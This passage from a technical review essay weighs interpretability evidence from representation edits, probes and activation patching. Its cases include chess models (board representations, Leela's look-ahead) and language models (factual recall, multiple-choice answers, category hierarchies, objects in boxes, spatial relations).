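The model most similar to Balogh and Jelasity's is in the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026). It has the same 12 layers and 768 dimensions, uses the same move notation, and was trained on 94 million Lichess games. Edits with linear probes had a success rate of 88 percent, measured by the probability the model gave to legal moves, compared with 41 percent for edits based on sparse autoencoders. Davis and colleagues report that probes were most accurate in later layers but edits worked best in earlier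 ones.

### Other differences between the experiments

Training data can't explain the whole disagreement, since one of Balogh and Jelasity's next-token models learned from the same Lichess games as Karvonen's. It may matter for their other models, because a model that learns to give every legal move equal probability could use its board representation differently from one that predicts human moves.

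Karvonen's probes also distinguish the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's, while Balogh and Jelasity's distinguish white from black, a labeling that worked badly in Othello. Balogh and Jelasity's separately trained probe for the Lichess next-token model gets about two squares wrong per board, compared with about 0.6 and 0.3 for Karvonen's best probes. Some of the errors that the board attack exploits may therefore come from the probe alone.

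A more basic difference is that editing a representation changes one part of the activation while keeping the game fixed, whereas searching for inputs that confuse a probe changes the game and, with it, every representation in the model. The search may find a game that confuses the probe about a square that doesn't affect the next move, or one that confuses the probe but not the model.

An illegal move doesn't show that the model failed to use its representation of the board. Among the most common errors were attempts to move a piece that couldn't move, for example because it was blocked or the player had to respond to a check. A model can make this mistake even when it represents the board correctly, if it has learned the rule badly.

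Balogh and Jelasity also point out that many models suddenly become unreliable in games longer than the 150-move training limit, and take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board. But GPT-2 models learn a separate vector for each position in the text, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach. These untrained vectors could disrupt any computation, including one that uses a board. Their LLaMA models, which encode text position differently, could make legal moves past the limit.

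Their claim that the models have not fully learned the rules is much better supported. In ordinary games, 99.85 percent of the Lichess next-token model's moves are legal, but after an opening of 60 random moves, the illegal-move attack succeeded against it 86 percent of the time. The model could still depend on its board representation, even if that representation is unreliable.

### An experiment that would decide it

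The clearest test would be to repeat Karvonen's deletion on Balogh and Jelasity's models, which are public. This would require "mine" and "yours" probes at every layer, and separate sets of games for choosing the layer and strength of the edit and for testing them. The main measure should be the share of moves that are legal only after the deletion, with random edits of equal size as a control.

If the edits worked in the middle layers and failed in the last one, the original conclusion would hold only for the last layer. If they failed at every layer in most of the models, Balogh and Jelasity would probably be right about those models, although poor probe directions could also make the edits fail. The edits would probably work in the middle layers of the Lichess next-token model, given the results from Karvonen and from Davis and colleagues. The results for models trained on random games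 or on all legal moves are harder to predict.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine whose neural network receives the current board as input, so the network doesn't need to reconstruct the board. The comparable question is whether it uses information about future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied this without the engine's usual search program, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

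Leela has a separate activation for each square, which makes it straightforward to patch one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, then patched in activations from the changed board. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had a large effect. When done after layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the change or in either of the player's moves lowered the log odds by only 0.55. A probe identified the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

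Patching a square replaces everything stored there, so patching alone doesn't show that the effect comes from information about the future move. A more specific experiment blocked attention from that square in heads that follow the movement of the relevant piece, such as a rook. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested, while doing the same in heads for other pieces had little effect.

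*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar effects for the player's third and fourth moves, although they varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Probes could read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies showed no significant direct role, except where a reply landed on the same square as one of the player's moves. Cruz notes that patching may miss effects spread across several components.

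Edits can also show why Leela gives a good move a low probability. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split a newer Leela network's computation into sparse features and removed them one at a time. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8 percent, lower than the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. They traced this to features that gave too much weight to a pawn's role in defense.

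*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports the most relevant result for the dispute. It identifies 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. The look-ahead still works in these puzzles. The paper tests this by removing a single attention weight, which carries information from the second move's square to the first's. In cases where patching detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer, the removal displaced that move from first place 29.9 percent of the time.

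Late layers tend to favor safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues edited layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously lost. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit probably makes play more aggressive in general, which suits puzzles, as well as uncovering answers the network had already found.

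Leela can therefore compute a correct answer, use it in later layers and still choose another move. A chess language model could likewise compute a correct board, use it and still choose an illegal move. This weakens the argument that an illegal move from a correctly decoded board shows that the model doesn't use the board.

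## What the method has found in language models

Edits to Othello-GPT's internal representations are easier to check than edits to a model of ordinary text. The Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the rules determine which moves should be legal after any edit. With ordinary text, nobody can list everything a model represents about a story, so we can't check that an edit changed one fact and left all the others alone, and usually no rule determines the correct output after the edit.

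Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) faced both problems in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, where they edited models' judgments of blame. They trained probes for five properties of a person's conduct, such as whether the person acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm. They subtracted each probe direction's overlap with the directions for the other four properties before using it in an edit. But a story has many other properties, and the direction may still overlap with those. They judged the edited answers against psychological theory, which predicts that strengthening any of the five properties tends to raise blame. The theory doesn't predict whether "low" should become "medium" or "high", so an edit can pass this test with an effect of the wrong size.

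Text also has several wordings for the same answer, whereas each Othello move has one token. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measures the probability that an answer begins with a given word by adding up its spellings:

$$P(\text{word}) = \sum_v P(v)\, P(\text{the word ends here} \mid v).$$

For "Paris", $v$ runs over "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a leading space. The second factor excludes "Parisian". The sum still omits "the French capital", so if an edit made the model switch to that phrase, the answer would seem to have disappeared.

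### Factual recall and causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The method obscures the subject of a prompt, such as "Colosseum", with noise, then restores activations from an ordinary run and scores them by how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The feed-forward activations with the largest effect were in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store the facts, although the pattern depends on the noise and on using probability as the measure.

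To confirm the location, Meng and colleagues edited the weights there. Their method, ROME, changes one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Colosseum is in Paris. They checked whether the model also gave the new answer to paraphrases of the prompt, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same. Edits did best on both checks at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and the paraphrase score peaked at the 18th layer. Checking similar subjects matters because teaching a model a new answer is easy. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning always produced the new answer but got nearly 90 percent of the prompts about similar subjects wrong.

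In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared layers and found that the tracing results did not predict where editing the weights worked best. They argue that, although tracing and editing seemed to point to the same location, a successful edit there leaves open whether edits work better where the tracing effect is larger, whether that location is necessary, and whether another one would work better.

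Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so an edit to one layer can outweigh what another contributes, which may explain the editing result. Suppose the feed-forward block in layer 18 adds 4 to the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris", and the block in layer 6 adds nothing. We can change the weights in layer 6 so that its block adds −10 whenever the subject is the Colosseum. The total falls from 4 to −6 and the model answers "Paris", although layer 6 had no part in the original answer. Whether a weight edit succeeds depends on what the layer can be made to add, while tracing measures what its activations contributed on this input. The editing result therefore doesn't refute the tracing result, but it does remove the main confirmation that the traced layers store the fact.

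The greatest weakness of causal tracing for attribution is that it doesn't show what information the restored activation contains. Noise on "Colosseum" hides which landmark the prompt is about, so restoring an activation that only identifies the landmark could bring back "Rome" if later layers looked up the city. Restoring it would also bring back the answer to a question about the Colosseum's age. To separate the landmark from its city, we would need a source run that changes one and keeps the other, such as a prompt about another landmark in Rome.

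### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem of wording, since the answer is a single letter. They also add a step, because the model must work out both which option is right and which letter goes with it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt study these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using school science questions and 100 trivial questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?"

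The paper's main evidence for two separate steps comes from a probe trained to predict the winning option. The letters were then shuffled while the options stayed in the same order. In the middle layers, at the line break after the last option, the probe still gave the position of the correct content but no longer the correct letter. In the late layers, just before the answer, the reverse was true. So the activations seem to contain the winning content first and its letter later.

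To test whether the models use this information, Wong and colleagues patched activations at the line break after an option. They copied only the coordinate along the direction of a probe for whether that option is correct, and copied the whole activation for comparison. The base prompt was the source prompt with either two letters or two contents swapped, and they matched options between the prompts by content or by letter. The table shows how much each patch recovered the source prompt's answer, measured with the logit of that answer's letter.

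| What is swapped, and how options are matched | Llama, correctness only | Llama, whole activation | Qwen, correctness only | Qwen, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, matched by content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Contents, matched by content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Contents, matched by letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

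The correctness coordinate has an effect only when the options are matched by letter. Wong and colleagues take this to mean that the coordinate is tied to the letter, but there is a simpler explanation. Suppose the source prompt has "(A) white" and "(B) grey", the base prompt has "(B) white" and "(A) grey", and white is correct. Matching by content copies the correctness of "white" in the source onto "white" in the base, which was already correct, so the edit changes almost nothing. Matching by letter marks "grey" as correct and "white" as incorrect, and the model then tends to answer A. This is good evidence that the model uses a mark for the correct option, but it doesn't show that the mark is tied to a letter.

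The first row separates content from letter more convincingly. Both activations come after the same correct content and differ mainly in the letter attached to it. Copying the correctness coordinate has no effect, while copying the whole activation fully restores the original letter in Llama and mostly restores it in Qwen. The activation at the line break therefore seems to encode the letter too, outside the correctness direction.

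The Llama result in the last row is more worrying, because one coordinate recovers 0.75 of the effect and the whole activation only 0.18. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat this pattern as a warning. Wong and colleagues suggest that it arises because the whole activation conflicts with the surrounding text. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and Qwen shows the opposite pattern.

The evidence is weakest for the early winner signal. Patching the winner probe's directions at the line break after the last option hardly changed the answer, while the same kind of edit at the final token before the answer had a recovery above 1. The early signal may be a by-product, with the final token getting its information directly from the marks on the individual options. It may also be one of several copies, in which case the unedited copies would preserve the answer. Patching the last line break together with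 the individual options would help distinguish these explanations.

### Places, people and their categories

A model also represents facts that are not in the prompt, such as that Tokyo is in Japan, Japan is in Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia is in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) edited such relations between places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in four Llama and Qwen models. They kept only the cases that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

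Their directions come from the model's own computation. Let $s$ be the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer and $o$ the activation for "Japan" at a later layer of a prompt like "Tokyo is part of Japan". They approximate the step from one to the other as

$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $W$ is the average of the derivatives of $o$ with respect to $s$ over eight training examples. Running the map backwards, with an approximate inverse of $W$ that keeps only its strongest directions, gives a direction $v$ for entities that belong to Japan. To move Tokyo to France, they edit the last token of "Tokyo" at every layer:

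$$x' = x_b + \beta\, \|x_b\|\, (v_{\text{France}} - v_{\text{Japan}}).$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, $\beta$ is 0.085. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, each edit moves the activation by about 12 percent of its length.

An edit succeeds if "France" becomes more likely than "Japan". For names with several tokens, such as "Eastern Asia", the score is the probability of the least likely token. To measure side effects, Sakata and colleagues applied the same edit to an entity from a third category, such as Cairo, and checked whether the model still correctly answered "Egypt".

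| Source of the directions, Llama 3.1 8B | Parent decoded correctly | Successful edits | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from child to parent | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average activation of the category's members | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The map produced successful edits 21 percentage points more often than a standard classifier, with only 2 points more side effects. Random directions of the same size succeeded in 0.14 percent of cases. The map probably does better than the classifier because it follows changes that later layers respond to, whereas the classifier only has to separate the labels.

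The success rate of 0.56 overstates the control over the answer, because an edit can succeed by making "France" more likely than "Japan" while a third country stays ahead of both. In a separate test on edits that changed only the direct parent, the new parent ranked first among the answer choices in 31.1 percent of queries, up from 1.0 percent before the edit. Results also varied by subject. On examples shared by all four models, edits in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 65 percent of the time for places but 12 percent for research topics. In Qwen3 14B, the method decoded the parents of organisms with 80 percent accuracy, but edits along the same directions succeeded 12 percent of the time.

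Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers about a city's region and continent stay consistent with its country when the country is edited, as they should if the model treats the three as a hierarchy. Changing a city's country from Japan to China should leave the region and continent unchanged, and after edits like this Llama 3.1 8B still ranked the right region and continent first about 85 percent of the time. Changing it from Japan to France should also change the region and continent. In edits like this, the country changed in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent.

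By these percentages, the edit changes the continent more often than the country. If the model worked out the continent from the edited country, the country should change at least as often as the continent. The difference between the directions for France and Japan probably includes a difference between Europe and Asia, and the edit seems to transfer this part more reliably than the country itself. Sakata and colleagues caution that their results do not show the change spreading step by step through the hierarchy.

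The side-effect test is also incomplete, because it checks whether the edit damages the model's predictions about other entities but not whether it changes other predictions about the same one. After an edit that places Tokyo in France, the model might also give the city a different language, currency or population. Some of these changes would follow reasonably from the edit and others would be errors, and nobody has a complete list of which are which.

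### Objects in boxes

The nearest counterpart to a game board is a text about a small world that changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that list the objects in seven boxes, give instructions to add, remove or move some of them, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". As with moves in a game, the rules for these instructions determine the right answer. The paper mainly tests CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

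The models do not seem to keep a complete record of which box each object is in. At the last token, linear probes for the box containing each mentioned object were less than 30 percent accurate, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were almost 90 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information only once it reaches the question. The results fit that conclusion, but failed probes are weaker evidence than failed edits. Linear probes for black and white discs also did badly on Othello-GPT, which turned out to represent the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead.

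When a model processed "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect at both "jar" and the box number that the jar had been removed. Tang and colleagues used projection to erase this information at one layer and one token at a time. In early layers, erasing it at "jar" made the model name the jar again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model apparently marks the jar as removed without using the information about which box it came from.

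This finding suggested that the model would make errors that ordinary tests had missed. In the original texts, each object appears in only one box, so a general mark for "removed" always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where such a mark should give a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model left out an object it should have named, and how often erasing the mark brought the object back.

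| Situation | CodeLlama-13B, object left out | Brought back by the edit | Llama-3.1-70B, object left out | Brought back by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hat is in Box 3, and the text removes a hat from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

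The two-pill example is the clearest. The hat example is ambiguous, because a person might assume the speaker had named the wrong box and meant the hat in Box 3. For the returned peach, the larger model made only about three errors in 300 texts, so its 50 percent repair rate means very little. CodeLlama made many errors, but erasing the mark often failed to fix them, probably because the model also has to keep track of the order of the instructions.

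The repair rates come from the best layer for each situation, so they are somewhat optimistic. CodeLlama is also not very good at the task. With one removal and a non-empty box, its complete answer was right only 32 percent of the time, although its first word was right 84 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the removal mark to the answer but did not find them.

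#### Separating ways of finding an object

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied the simpler task of finding a fact in a list that does not change. The source prompt was designed so that each hypothesis about the patched activation predicts a different answer. For example, the base prompt might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source prompt would then be "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

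We then patch the activation at the last token from the source run into the base run. The answer should be "jam" if the activation carries a position in the list (here, second), "ale" if it carries the name "Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the source answer. One edit can therefore distinguish three kinds of content. If we checked only whether the answer changed, all three would count as successes.

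In longer lists, with 20 groups of three linked items each, position controlled Gemma-2-2B-it's answers near the beginning and end but explained only about 20 percent of its behavior in the middle, where the name and the direct pointer mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. The method that a patch reveals at the start of a list may therefore differ from the one the same model uses to find an item ten lines later.

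#### Changing where an object is

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tried to edit an object's position as Llama 3.2 3B represents it. They added directions for words such as "left" and "behind" to the model's activations, then asked where the object was. The answer matched the edit in 74.3 percent of 600 tests overall, but in only 5 percent of those for "behind". They made the edit at the final token, just before the answer, so it may have made a word such as "left" more likely without changing the represented position.

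In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) avoided most of this problem. Their prompts describe two or three objects and then ask, for example, whether the blue square is to the left or right of the green triangle. They edited the activations at the objects' names in the question. To get a direction for each location, they subtracted each object's average activation from its activations, then averaged the results over all objects in that location. These averages include both objects whose position is being asked about and objects used as the point of comparison. An object on the left goes with the answer "left" in the first case and "right" in the second, so the answer word's effect on the average should mostly cancel out.

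They then swapped the locations of the two objects by adding the difference between the two averages. At the best layer, this reversed the preferred answer in 47.4 percent of cases for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 65.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and 46.4 percent for Mistral-Nemo. Random directions of equal size, directions from shuffled labels and directions for the other spatial axis had much weaker effects. In related models that received pictures instead of descriptions, the same edit reversed 75 to 94 percent of answers.

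Patching also traced this information to the objects' names in the description. When Song and colleagues replaced the activations there, the locations represented at the same names in the question shifted too. The edits at the question worked best in middle layers, as in the chess and Othello models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text about spatial movement, where patching worked best in layers 14 to 18 and had little effect in the final layers.

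These experiments used simple grids, fixed question templates and the four relations left, right, above and below. Song and colleagues also measured only the relation in the question. In Othello, we can check every legal move after an edit. A similar test here would swap two objects and then ask about the third, whose position should stay the same.

### Use, location and content

| Case | Does the model use it? | Where is it? | What does it contain? |
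|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Yes, since restoring the activation brings back the answer | Middle layers at the subject, depending on the measure; open for the weights | Possibly only the subject's identity |
| Multiple choice | Yes for the mark on each option; doubtful for the early winner signal | The line break after each option | Whether the option is correct, separate from its letter |
| Categories | Yes, but much less for some subjects and models | Unknown, because the edit covers every layer | The category, mixed with the larger group it belongs to |
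| Objects in boxes | Yes for the removal mark | The removed object's name, in early layers | That the object is gone, but not from which box |

In all four cases, at least one edit changes the answer in the expected direction, so the evidence that the models use their representations is the strongest overall. The success rates don't show which model relies most on its representation, because the studies define success differently. In one study, success means that one category overtakes another. In another, it means that a missing object returns, and in a third, that a logit recovers part of its original value.

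The evidence for location is more uneven, and knowing the location often reveals little about the content. Causal tracing, for example, identifies a precise layer and token but restores everything the activation contains. The category edits target one relation but apply at every layer, so they cannot show where the model represents it. The multiple-choice study comes closer to showing both location and content, because it compares one coordinate with the complete activation at the same line break.

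The box study gives the best evidence of what a representation contains. If the mark had included the box, removing one pill should not have hidden the other. But the other pill was missing from the model's answers and often returned once the mark was gone, which supports the view that the model had stored the mark without the box. Of the four studies, only this one used an edit to predict a new kind of mistake in unedited text and then found it.
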